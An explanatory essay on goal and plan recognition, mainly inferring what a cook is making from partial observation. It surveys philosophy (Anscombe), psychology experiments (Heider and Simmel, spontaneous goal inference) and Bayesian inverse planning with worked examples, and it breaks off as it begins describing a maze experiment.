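# Inferring what someone is trying to do from part of what they do

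## The problem of guessing a goal from part of an activity

Goal recognition is the inference of what a person is trying to achieve from part of what they do. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each tried to explain how. Most of the difficulty is that different activities can start the same way. For example, a cook who fills a large pot with water and sets it on the stove might be making soup, pasta, stock or boiled potatoes, or sterilising jam jars.

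Cooks can also make the same dish in different ways. One cook making soup chops the vegetables first and fills the pot last. Another fries an onion in the pot before adding water, and a third uses a carton of stock instead of water. So the observer can't assign a single goal to each act, or rule out soup just because the usual first step hasn't happened. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, call the problem "highly underconstrained" because many combinations of beliefs and desires typically fit any stretch of behaviour.

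A correct guess, though, helps an observer both describe and predict what someone does. Perrault, Allen and Cohen observe in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* that people judge a series of physical acts coherent largely by whether the acts seem to contribute to one overall goal, and that an observer can then often describe the whole series by naming the goal. "She's making soup" replaces a list of twenty movements and gives a fair idea of the next ten.

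### Goals, subgoals and plans

A *goal* is the outcome a person is acting to bring about. Here, the word covers only outcomes the person can reach within minutes or hours, such as a finished soup. A *subgoal* is an intermediate outcome that serves the goal, such as boiled water or peeled carrots. A *plan* is the series of steps the person intends to take to reach the goal. The order of the steps is often only partly fixed. A cook can peel the carrots before or after the water boils, but has to put them in the pot before they can cook.

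*Goal recognition* is working out which goal a person has. *Plan recognition* is working out the steps as well, including those the observer missed and those still to come. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) illustrates recognition problems with a breakfast. Alice and her robot are making either coffee, which takes a mug and ground beans, or juice, which takes a glass and pressed oranges. They are also making either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. If Alice picks up a mug, a goal recognition program only has to identify coffee as the goal, while a plan recognition program must also work out that somebody still has to grind the beans, which the robot needs in order to help. The mug doesn't show whether Alice is making the bagel or the cereal, because she has two goals at once and the mug is relevant to only one of them.

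Mirsky and colleagues separate both tasks from activity recognition, which turns a noisy stream of sensor readings into labels such as "chopping". They also advise against the popular phrase "intent recognition", because readers can rarely tell which meaning of "intent" a researcher has in mind. Philosophers use the word for at least two different mental states, and soldiers use it for what the senior officer wanted to happen.

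### What the observer does not see

Observers almost always work from *partial observation*, meaning they see only some of the activity. Sometimes this is because the activity is unfinished. For example, an observer might see a pot on the stove and some uncut carrots, and guess that the cook is making soup. Each new step will test that guess, but an observer who wants to help can't wait to be certain, because by then the soup will be made.

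An observer who arrives late or glances at a phone misses some of the cook's steps. Those steps often leave traces, such as peelings on the board or a wet colander in the sink, and the observer can try to work out from them what the cook did.

A different problem arises when part of the scene stays out of view throughout, for example because a wall blocks the fridge. An observer with a clear view who never sees the cook go to the fridge has some reason to doubt that the cook is making a cream soup, but an observer who can't see the fridge does not. All of these problems can occur in one evening, and the observer can also make mistakes, such as taking the sugar for the salt.

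The cook's attitude to the observer also matters. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) defines *keyhole recognition* as the case where the person acting either doesn't know about the observer or doesn't care. In *intended recognition*, the person is trying to make the plan known, as when a cook holds up an empty salt jar and looks at a friend. Cohen and Perrault point out in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* that people who are communicating expect others to recognise their plans and may go out of their way to make that easier. The same gesture therefore carries more information when the cook makes it for an observer, because the cook chose it partly for being easy to understand.

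Inferring a plan is easier when the speaker is happy to have it known, but the listener still has to fill in most of it from the situation. Blaylock imagines a robot that is asked, "Do you have a watch?" Someone who has just looked at a bare wrist wants to know the time. Someone in the middle of an argument about which watches robots wear wants to know the make. Someone trapped in a burning room with a roll of duct tape and a pencil wants to use the watch. Other people try to hide what they are doing, such as a cook making a surprise birthday cake, and Mirsky and colleagues call this case adversarial recognition. Most kitchen watching is of the keyhole kind, since the cook knows that somebody is in the doorway and carries on making dinner.

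### One movement, several correct descriptions

Suppose the observer asks the cook instead of guessing. The cook is turning the tap to fill a pot, filling the pot to make soup, and making soup to feed friends who are coming over. "Turning a tap", "filling a pot", "making soup" and "feeding guests" are all correct descriptions of what the cook is doing at the sink.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built an account of action on chains like this one. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it asks for the person's reasons, not for evidence or a mere cause. Her main example is a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, refills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. Each description in this series gives the intention with which he does the thing described before it. Such a chain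 often includes things that are not happening yet, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. The cook at the sink, for example, has no guests in the house yet.

Many true descriptions of what someone is doing don't belong in the chain. The cook is also wetting a sleeve and adding to the water bill. Anscombe considers a version of the pumping man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. He doesn't give poisoning as a reason for pumping, though Anscombe goes on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by announcing them. An observer who infers goals from effects will mistake many outcomes that people merely put up with for things they are trying to achieve.

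Anscombe also gives a test for whether someone is doing one thing in order to achieve another. If they are, they can't calmly accept being told that the second won't happen if they do the first, and still have the same intention. A cook preparing a pot of water for soup will argue or stop if told that the stove is broken and no soup will come of it, but will shrug if told that the water won't make any difference to the bill, because changing the bill wasn't the goal.

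An outsider can see quite a lot of what someone intends, according to Anscombe. A description of what a man is doing will usually name things he is doing intentionally, and she held that an inquiry into intention should start with what physically takes place, before turning to the contents of the mind. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, doubts that this tells us what intentions are. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but nobody concludes that electrons depend on blips. Speaks is probably right, but an observer needs only the weaker part of Anscombe's claim, that conduct is good evidence of intention.

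In another of her examples, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in his record. Goal recognition is harder than the detective's job because it means working out the man's list from what is in his basket when he is only halfway round the shop.

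Goal recognition in this everyday sense is about the middle levels. Filling the pot is a subgoal, making soup is a goal, and feeding the guests tonight is about the broadest aim we would still call a goal. The grip on the tap and the turn of the wrist are below these levels. Things that last longer than an evening, such as a desire to eat less meat or a generous character, are above them or outside the chain. Anscombe draws a similar distinction when she says that "motive" is a wider notion than "intention". Saying that a man killed for revenge refers to something that has already happened, and saying that he acted out of friendship puts his act in a certain light. Neither names a result that he is working towards.

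Beliefs are also distinct from goals, but an observer often needs to consider them to infer the goal. For example, a cook might open an empty cupboard because they want carrots and wrongly believe the carrots are in there.

### Bayes' rule for goals

A short formula from probability theory states how a guess about a goal should depend on the evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

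The first term on the right, P(goal), is the *prior*, which is how probable the goal is before the observer has seen any actions. It depends on things like the time of day, the weather and what this household usually eats. The second term, P(actions | goal), is the *likelihood*, which is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. To estimate it, the observer has to imagine what someone who wanted soup would do in this kitchen. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, which is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions.

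The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the product for every *candidate goal*, meaning every goal under consideration, and then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to one. A goal that isn't among the candidates therefore gets no probability, however well it would have explained what the cook did.

To compare two candidates, the observer can divide one posterior by the other, and the total cancels:

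P(soup | actions) / P(pasta | actions) = [P(soup) / P(pasta)] × [P(actions | soup) / P(actions | pasta)]

People making soup and people making pasta both fill large pots. If they do so about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and seeing someone fill a pot barely changes the observer's prior. Chopping a carrot is more common when making soup, so seeing it shifts the guess toward soup.

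People can easily confuse the likelihood, which is the probability of an action given a goal, with the posterior, which is the probability of the goal given the action. Almost everyone who boils a lobster fills a large pot first, so the likelihood is very high. But few people boil a lobster on a Tuesday, so the posterior probability that someone filling a large pot that day plans to boil one is still low.

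Baker and colleagues argue that an observer should infer goals using probabilities because there is too much uncertainty to deduce them. People only approximate the best way of reaching a goal, and they sometimes do something unexpected. If an observer strictly assumed that cooks take the efficient route, a single detour to look at the garden would rule out soup as the cook's goal, whereas in a probabilistic treatment it would only make soup somewhat less likely. Plan recognition can use the same probabilistic approach, with whole plans in place of goals.

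### Early research on the problem

None of this shows that people carry out any such calculation. Experiments on how observers respond go back further than the formal models, to *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Heider and Simmel made a film by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time over a sheet of glass. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and told them only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. The other woman used geometric terms until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he".

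Heider and Simmel asked a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people and to answer questions about them. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed much less about the wider reasons behind this short-term goal. Half described two men fighting over a woman, 11 attributed the fight to the big triangle's bullying nature, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. The questions contributed to the agreement about the disc, since "Why did the circle go into the house?" implies that the disc acted for a reason. But in the first group, which had no such prompt, 11 of the 14 viewers who gave a source for the same movement also described hiding or running for shelter.

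The viewers quickly inferred the shapes' personalities from their movements. Thirty-five of the 36 used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and almost every story portrayed it that way, even when the other two shapes had teased it into the fight.

Heider and Simmel wrote, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves." A shape that enters a house may be hiding, chasing somebody or being forced in. When the large triangle went in, viewers said that it was pursuing the disc. Heider and Simmel thought viewers were interpreting the entry in light of the next scene, in which the triangle chases the disc around inside. A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human action, but their stories varied widely, from a jailbreak to a parable about Fate.

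The experiment is good evidence that people readily see goals, but not that they see them accurately. The cardboard shapes had no goals, so no answer could be correct, and Heider and Simmel said they weren't studying correctness. Much later research also relies on this one film. Concern about that reliance prompted *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a study using 32 new animations.

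In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that observers draw on *scripts*, which are stored outlines of the usual roles and order of events in familiar routines, such as a meal in a restaurant. A reader who learns that a woman ordered fish and later left a tip will assume that she ate the fish, because the script contains that step. Blaylock describes two programs that came out of this work. SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used scripts to understand stories, including newspaper articles, and could then summarise them or answer questions about them. PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism) also used knowledge of plans. Scripts help only when someone is following a routine, so knowledge of plans is useful in other cases, such as when a cook is improvising with leftovers.

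Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) gave the problem its standard statement in *The plan recognition problem*, placing it at the intersection of psychology and artificial intelligence. The task was to infer a person's goal from a sequence of their actions and organise the actions into a structure showing which ones serve which subgoals. They presented their program, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory of how observers understand a single person's actions.

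Blaylock describes earlier experiments in which people read a description of a series of actions and stopped at intervals to summarise what the actor was trying to do. Even when the actions were thoroughly ambiguous, the readers offered only one hypothesis. If they lacked details, they gave a vague one, such as "John is getting something to eat", and they replaced it if a later action ruled it out. Most later programs have instead kept many hypotheses and discarded some as evidence came in. The finding suggests that people consider one hypothesis at a time, but asking for a summary encourages a single answer, and readers who reported one guess may have had others in mind.

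BELIEVER was also incomplete. When its hypothesis failed, the program was supposed to generate a set of possible revisions and pick one, but Schmidt and colleagues never defined how it should choose. Probability offers a way to rank hypotheses, but the field was slow to adopt it. Kautz (1991) complained that nearly all work on plan recognition had dealt with specific kinds of recognition in specific domains. The general theory that he and James Allen had proposed in 1986, with cooking as its example, used logic without probabilities. During the 1990s researchers built probabilistic programs that followed stories or inferred what a software user needed.

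Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum then brought probability back to psychology in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. They treated the observer as someone who runs a planner in reverse, an approach called *inverse planning*. Most models of this kind start from a short, fixed list of candidate goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't explain how observers think of the candidates. When a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen, an observer immediately thinks of a snack or a cup of tea without being given a list.

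## What people notice, and how readily they see a goal in it

Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a chase in the movements of three cardboard shapes, though nobody had told the first group to look for one. In *‘Obsessed with goals’*, Csibra and Gergely describe a strong human inclination, present from early in life, to interpret other people's behaviour as directed at goals. They think this is useful mainly because observers who know someone's goal can predict the next movement during an action, and can learn from what they see, as a child might learn what a whisk is for by watching somebody beat eggs.

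People also see goals in movements that achieve nothing visible. Schachner and Carey (2013) argue in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions* that when people can't explain an intentional movement in any other way, they take the movement itself to be the goal. For example, if a cook turns two full circles on the way from the sink to the stove, an observer who can't think of another reason for the turns will probably decide that the cook is dancing.

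### Seeing a goal without a prompt

Asking people what someone wants prompts them to think of a goal, as Heider and Simmel's questions did. Psychologists who study *spontaneous goal inference*, which happens without such a prompt, therefore test for it indirectly, mostly with written descriptions of behaviour.

*Automatic goal inferences* (Hassin, Aarts and Ferguson, 2005) reports four studies of whether people infer goals automatically. The first two used a surprise memory test with words as hints. In an invented example, a participant reads that Ruth took some carrots out of the fridge and looked for the peeler, and the hint "cooking" later helps them recall the sentence. The sentence didn't contain that word, so the participant probably thought of cooking while reading it. Hassin and colleagues tested behaviour that seemed to lead straight to its goal and behaviour where something seemed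 to be in the way, as if Ruth's peeler had gone missing.

The weakness of this method is that the hint might work even if the participant never thought of cooking until the hint appeared. In *Discourse Comprehension*, a review of research on reading, Graesser, Millis and Zwaan (1997) warn that memory tests given afterwards are a poor way to find out what happens in readers' minds as they read. Hassin and colleagues therefore used two faster tests. In one, the participant sees a word and says whether it was in the text. Someone who has already inferred that Ruth is cooking should find it harder to say that "cooking" wasn't there. In the other, the participant only has to say whether a string of letters is a real word, which should take less time if the idea is already in mind. Hassin and colleagues concluded that people infer goals automatically as they take in the behaviour.

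People also infer lasting traits from behaviour, and social psychologists long concentrated on these. If a cook carries soup to a sick neighbour, an observer might infer a goal (feeding the neighbour) or a trait (kindness). Malle and Holbrook (2012) point out that researchers can compare the timing of such inferences only if they measure several kinds in the same study. Van Overwalle and colleagues (2012) did this in four experiments, reported in *Spontaneous Goal Inferences are often Inferred Faster than Spontaneous Trait Inferences*. Participants read texts that suggested both goals and traits, then took a recognition test in which they could wrongly "remember" a word that the text had only implied. The experimenters varied how long participants had to respond.

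Participants showed signs of inferring goals even when they had to respond within 350 milliseconds, but showed signs of inferring traits only when there was no deadline and the behaviour also implied a goal. Van Overwalle and colleagues suggest that people often infer a goal first and then infer the trait from it. Heider and Simmel's viewers might also have come to see the large triangle as a bully in this way.

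The deadline of a third of a second applied to the test, which participants took after reading the text. The experiments therefore show how quickly people can retrieve a goal they have already inferred, not how quickly they can infer one. The paper's title slightly overstates this result.

The same caution applies to recordings of brain activity. Van Der Cruyssen, Van Duynslaeger and colleagues (2009), in *ERP time course and brain areas of spontaneous and intentional goal inferences*, had people read several sentences that strongly implied a goal. The last word of a further sentence then made the behaviour either consistent with the goal or irrelevant to it. Irrelevant behaviour produced a stronger P200, an electrical response about 200 milliseconds after the word. In similar experiments on traits, the corresponding response came at about 600 milliseconds. But the readers had already inferred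 the goal from the earlier sentences, so the 200 milliseconds is how long they took to notice that something didn't fit.

In the six studies of *Goal contagion*, Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004) briefly exposed participants to behaviour that implied a goal, then gave them a chance to pursue the same goal in a different way and setting. They report that participants tended to pursue it, which would be hard to explain if participants hadn't inferred the goal. Other researchers have failed to replicate many experiments from this period in which a brief exposure changed people's behaviour, so these results deserve less weight than the memory and recognition tests.

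Psychologists use "automatic" for several properties that don't always occur together. A process can start without intention, run without awareness, need little attention, or be hard to stop. The experiments above give good evidence that people infer goals without intending to, because nobody asked the participants to infer anything. They give much weaker evidence that people do so without awareness, since someone who isn't asked about a thought may still be aware of having it. A short deadline limits time rather than attention, so it doesn't show whether a distracted observer would make the inference. And no experimenter told participants to avoid inferring goals, so these experiments don't show whether the inference is hard to stop.

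Deliberate and spontaneous goal inference may be similar. Van Overwalle (2012), in *Spontaneous and Intentional Social Inferences*, notes that the two start at about the same time and involve overlapping brain areas, and argues that they share a process. If he is right, an observer who is asked what the cook is making continues an inference they had already begun.

### Which goals readers infer

Someone watching a person chop a carrot could infer many goals, from holding the carrot still to feeding the guests. *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (Graesser, Singer and Trabasso, 1994) proposes an account of which goals readers infer. In this constructionist theory, readers search for meaning, including explanations of why the actions and events in a story occur. They infer a *superordinate* goal, a broader goal that an action serves, because it explains the action.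 They don't normally infer *subordinate* goals, which "merely elaborate the details about how actions are executed". Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019) identifies this line as central to the theory.

The theory therefore predicts that someone who reads "Ruth chopped a carrot" will infer that she is making a meal, but not that she first got a firm grip on the knife. In Anscombe's chain of descriptions, readers move up by asking "Why?" rather than down by asking "How?" The theory also predicts that they won't usually infer an action's consequences, because consequences don't explain the action.

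Under a rival minimalist theory, readers make only those inferences that rest on easily available information or that they need to connect neighbouring sentences. The theory allows for some goal inferences but gives goals no special status. The two theories' predictions are most likely to differ for readers who have little time. Long and Golding (1993), in *Superordinate goal inferences*, noted earlier evidence that readers infer superordinate goals when there is a long delay before the test. They then presented stories in rapid succession on a screen and left only 250 milliseconds between the start of the prompt and the start of the test word. The results depended on how well readers had answered simple comprehension questions, so it is risky to say that every reader makes such inferences regardless of skill.

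The texts themselves are another concern. Graesser, Millis and Zwaan call passages written for experiments "textoids", and complain that far too many are choppy and pointless. Participants may process such passages unnaturally if they read dozens of them or if the experimenter keeps interrupting with test words. The three researchers recommend believing a result only when several methods agree. The evidence for goal inference meets that standard reasonably well, since surprise recall, recognition tests and brain recordings give consistent results.

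But inferring a goal is easier from even a good text than from watching someone in a kitchen. The writer has already picked out the actions worth mentioning, so readers can assume that each one is there for a reason. An observer in the kitchen sees the cook chop a carrot, scratch an ear, move a newspaper and glance at the clock, and has to decide which of these actions matter.

### Movement and gaze

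People's hand movements give some information about what they will do next. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018) describes an experiment in which observers watched people grasp something and judged whether they meant to drink or pour from it. The observers were right about 74 percent of the time for drinking and 73 percent for pouring, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A statistical model that classified the movements by their measured features predicted almost the same scores, which supports the idea that the observers relied on slight differences in the movements.

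An observer with these scores says "drink" for 74 percent of the movements made to drink and for 27 percent of those made to pour. By Bayes' rule, a judgement of "drink" therefore multiplies the odds of drinking against pouring by 0.74 / 0.27, or about 2.7. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than what an observer can often learn from looking at the table. The observers also had only two goals to choose from, so they did not have to consider others, such as washing the object or moving it out of the way.

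The same feature of a movement can also have several causes. People commonly hold a cup by its handle to drink from it, and grip its whole body to clear it away. But they also use whichever grip is easier. If the handle points away from the hand, a person may pick up the cup by its body and still drink from it. An observer who can't see which way the handle points doesn't know how strongly the grip indicates the person's goal.

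People also move differently depending on their mood and habits. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, propose that observers allow for this by learning how efficiently a particular person usually moves and judging that person's later movements against it. A slow, wandering walk to the fridge would then suggest indecision in a cook who usually moves briskly, but not in one who often wanders. A guest who has never seen the cook before couldn't make this comparison.

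Gaze can signal a goal earlier than the hands do, because people usually look at what they are about to pick up. If a cook looks at the top cupboard while both hands are still in the sink, a friend can open it for them. Adults and children who are watching an action also look ahead, and their eyes typically reach its goal before the action is complete. But cooks also look at things they don't intend to use. A cook hunting for the salt may look at every other jar on the shelf first. A glance at the salt also doesn't show whether it is for soup or for pasta water.

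### Objects and setting

Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, tested how the surroundings of a movement affect the brain's response to it. They scanned the brains of 23 adults who watched video clips of a hand grasping a cup, either against an empty background or in one of two scenes. One scene looked like a table just before tea. *Predicting the Future* (2005), a summary of the study, describes a mug of tea with a teapot, a pitcher of cream and a plate of cookies, all neatly arranged. The other scene looked like the same table afterwards, with an empty mug, a pitcher on its side, a crumpled napkin and some crumbs. Other clips showed the scenes without a hand.

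Iacoboni and colleagues made sure that participants couldn't infer the goal from the grip. Each scene included equal numbers of grasps by the handle and around the body of the cup, and the hand always used the grip that suited the position of the handle. When questioned after the scan, all 23 participants said that the hand was picking up the cup to drink in the tidy scene and to clear up in the messy one. Because the grasps were the same in both scenes, the difference in their answers came from the objects.

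In terms of Bayes' rule, the grasp was about equally likely under both goals, so it couldn't favour either. The objects changed the goals' prior probabilities, since people rarely try to drink from an empty mug.

The experimenters told 11 of the participants only to watch the clips. They told the other 12 to pay attention to the objects and the grips, and to work out the intention. Both groups explained the grasps equally well afterwards. That is weaker evidence of spontaneous inference than it seems, because the people who only watched might have worked out their answers when questioned. The brain recordings avoid this problem. An area on the right side of the frontal lobe responded more strongly to a grasp within a scene than to a grasp or a scene alone, and its response didn't differ between the two groups. Iacoboni and colleagues take this as a sign of automatic processing, but with so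 few people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

The same area responded much more strongly to the drinking clips than to the clearing-up clips, but its response did not differ reliably between the two scenes when no hand appeared. Iacoboni and colleagues infer that the area, which they associate with mirror neurons (cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees the same act), represents the reason for the grasp. They suggest that it responded more to drinking because drinking is the more common and practised action. But the area might then respond more to any familiar sequence, whether or not it represents anyone's intention. The participants' answers are easier to interpret than the scans and are enough to show that objects can determine which goal people see.

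The experimenters chose two scenes that each suggested one obvious goal, but most tables suggest a goal less clearly. A half-full mug beside an empty plate could mean that someone is about to drink, clear up or reheat the tea. Objects also stay where people leave them. Carrots on a counter may be for tonight's soup, or they may be from a shopping trip an hour ago and unrelated to what the cook is making.

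### The room

Even an empty kitchen contains evidence about goals, because somebody decided where to put the stove and the sink. In *From chopped to cooked*, Yang, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use such evidence without seeing a cook. Each participant saw 18 still pictures of kitchens in the style of the video game *Overcooked*, in which cooks move around a grid to collect, chop and combine ingredients. The arrangement of counters and cutting boards varied between pictures.

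In one version, each kitchen had supplies of tomatoes, onions and lettuce, so a cook could make either a tomato salad or an onion salad. Some participants used a slider to judge which salad the designer had in mind, and others estimated how long each salad would take to make. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers for each kitchen. The difference between the two estimated times predicted the judgements about the designer almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 out of a possible 1. When the second group thought a kitchen made tomato salad relatively quick, the first group tended to think it was designed for tomato salad.

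Yang and colleagues also wrote a planning program that approximated the fewest steps a cook would need for each salad. Its step counts predicted the judgements less well, with a correlation of 0.75. They matched people's time estimates closely but not perfectly, with correlations of 0.68 for tomato salad and 0.82 for onion salad. When people judge what a kitchen is for, they seem to rely on how long they think the work would take, even when their estimates are wrong.

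This doesn't prove that each participant imagined a cook walking around the kitchen. The correlations are between averages over many people, which hide individual differences. A participant could have noticed only that the tomatoes were closer to the cutting board than the onions were. In a small grid, that shortcut would often give the same answer as a full mental simulation.

In the second version, people did seem to use a shortcut. Participants judged whether the designer had meant the kitchen for one cook or for two cooks making a tomato salad together. If they were imagining the work, their judgements should have followed the time a second cook would save, but the correlation was only 0.59. Yang and colleagues then looked at how many cutting boards each kitchen had, since people could take two boards as a sign of two cooks without imagining the work. When they added the number of boards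 to the time estimates, the correlation rose to 0.97. For the planning program, it rose from 0.44 to 0.95.

The estimated time savings accounted for about 35 percent of the variation between kitchens, and the savings and the boards together accounted for about 94 percent. Yang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they hadn't set out to test the idea, and it needs repeating with new kitchens. But the shortcut is sensible, because counting the boards is much easier than imagining two people trying not to bump into each other, and a designer who expects one cook has little reason to provide a second board.

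In a further experiment, people designed kitchens instead of judging them. They placed the furniture differently depending on which salad they wanted the cook to make. When the cook knew which salad to make, participants placed the furniture to save steps. When the cook didn't know, participants tended to block the way to the onions, so that the cook could make only a tomato salad. An observer can therefore learn something about the designer's goal from what a room prevents as well as from what it makes easy.

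However, the designer's goal isn't always the cook's goal. A kitchen with flour and water next to a long counter may well belong to someone who often makes pasta, which raises the prior for pasta on any given evening, but we can't tell from the layout whether they are making it tonight. Many people also cook in rented kitchens that somebody else designed with no particular dish in mind.

### Using the cues together

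If the cook picks up a jug of water next to a stove with a large pot on it, the hand movement may suggest pouring, but it doesn't show whether the water is for the pot or for the basil on the windowsill. A pile of chopped carrots and onions makes the pot more likely, but the cook could be making either soup or stock. The kitchen's layout might favour big batches of either.

An observer can combine cues like these by multiplying their effects on the odds. Suppose the pot and the vegetables lead the observer to think the cook is nine times as likely to pour from the jug as to drink from it. The hand then moves in a way that looks like drinking. If that judgement is as reliable as those in the grasping experiment, this weaker cue divides the odds by 2.7, so the observer is less sure but still thinks pouring is more than three times as likely as drinking.

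Simple multiplication is correct only if, for each goal, one cue doesn't affect how likely the other is. The cup with its handle turned away breaks this condition because its position partly determines the grip. An observer's expectations can also change what they see. McDonough and colleagues (2025) had people hear someone state a goal, watch the person's hand reach towards objects, and report where the hand was when it disappeared. They reported it as closer to the object that best suited the stated goal than it really was. The effect was more robust when the reach was ambiguous. It didn't occur when the person mentioned the same objects without wanting them, for example by saying "I'm really not hungry!" So an observer who already expects soup may see the cook's hand as closer to the carrots than it is, and then count that as further evidence for soup.

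## Judging a goal by how well it explains the actions

An observer who combines cues by multiplying odds needs to know how likely each action is under each goal. Nobody has counted how often people making soup chop a carrot before opening the stock, and a count from one kitchen would be little use in another with a different layout or a broken stove. Inverse planning instead calculates these likelihoods by assuming that people usually choose fairly efficient ways to reach their goals. For each candidate goal, the observer works out what someone with that goal would sensibly do, then checks how well it matches what the cook did.

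### From costs to probabilities

Suppose the observer first considers soup as the goal. For each thing the cook could do next, the observer estimates how much work would remain before the soup was finished. The observer could measure this in minutes, metres or effort, but steps are the easiest to count. Filling the pot might leave ten steps, while filling the kettle would leave twelve, because the cook would still need to get out a pot and pour the water into it.

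The observer then turns the costs into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(−βQ(s, a′))

The current state of the kitchen is s, the candidate goal is g, and the action is a. Q(s, a) is the remaining cost of reaching that goal if the cook does a now and then acts efficiently. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so each extra unit of cost shrinks the result by the same factor. The sum covers every action a′ the cook could take, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the rule in this form. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, leave out the minus sign because they count costs as negative numbers.

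Finally, the observer uses the probability of the observed action as the likelihood in Bayes' rule and multiplies it by the goal's prior. When the cook acts again, the posteriors become the new priors, and the observer re-estimates the costs from the new state of the kitchen.

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the observer expects the cook to take the shortest option. If β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from watching. If the cook has two options and one is two steps shorter, the formula gives the shorter one a probability of 88 percent when β is 1 and 98 percent when β is 2. An observer with a very high β treats any detour as nearly impossible, and so can misjudge cooks who make mistakes. The value of β also depends on the unit used to measure length. Someone who counts half-steps gets numbers twice as large and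 needs half the β to make the same predictions, so β on its own doesn't measure how rational the observer thinks the cook is.

The formula depends only on differences in cost between actions. It doesn't penalize soup for taking forty steps when tea takes five, because the extra steps appear in every term of soup's fraction and cancel out. An observer who thinks people seldom start long jobs on a weeknight has to include that belief in the prior.

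### A pot and a carrot

Suppose the observer starts with a prior of 0.5 for pasta, 0.3 for soup and 0.2 for tea, and uses a β of 1. The cook can fill either a pot or a kettle. Using the pot saves two steps if the goal is pasta or soup, but adds two if the goal is tea. The cook fills the pot.

The formula gives a probability of 0.88 that someone making pasta or soup would do this, and 0.12 that someone making tea would. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.440 for pasta, 0.264 for soup and 0.024 for tea. Dividing each by their total, 0.728, gives posteriors of about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The pot nearly rules out tea, but the odds of pasta over soup are still five to three.

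Next, the cook could open the pasta or cut a carrot. Cutting the carrot adds one step if the goal is pasta, saves two if it is soup, and makes no difference if it is tea. The cook cuts the carrot, so soup now best explains the cook's actions.

| Goal | Prior | Probability of filling the pot | After the pot | Probability of cutting the carrot | After the carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
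| Soup | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Tea | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The observer still gives pasta a one in three chance, which seems reasonable, since people put carrots in pasta sauce. The same two actions would give soup a probability of about 0.83 if β were 2, but only 0.49 if β were 0.5, with pasta close behind at 0.42.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares two goals using the logarithm of their odds, so the evidence from each action is added or subtracted instead of multiplied. The log odds of soup against pasta start at −0.51. The pot adds nothing and the carrot adds 1.19, which brings the total to 0.68, or odds of about two to one for soup.

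The observer can also use the posteriors to predict what the cook will do next. Suppose the next choice is between adding a stock cube and opening the pasta, and the stock cube saves two steps for soup, adds two for pasta and makes no difference for tea. The observer works out how likely the stock cube is under each goal, weights these probabilities by the posteriors and adds them up, which gives about 62 percent. An observer who assumed the goal was soup would say 88 percent, and would underestimate the chance that the cook opens the pasta.

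The inference depends as much on what the cook could have done instead as on what the cook did. If the kettle is broken, a cook who wants tea also has to use the pot, so seeing the cook fill the pot should leave the observer's probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real situations offer many alternatives, and someone has to decide which to include. The model in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) at first gave equal weight to every alternative in a generated set. After looking at the model's errors, the researchers added a version that gives more weight to the alternatives relevant to the question when an action is surprising. This is a plausible account of what people do, but it needs testing on new data because it was added after the errors were known.

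### Aliens in a maze

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested inverse planning against people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each maze had a wall running up from the bottom, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached its goal, and viewers rated how likely each goal was.

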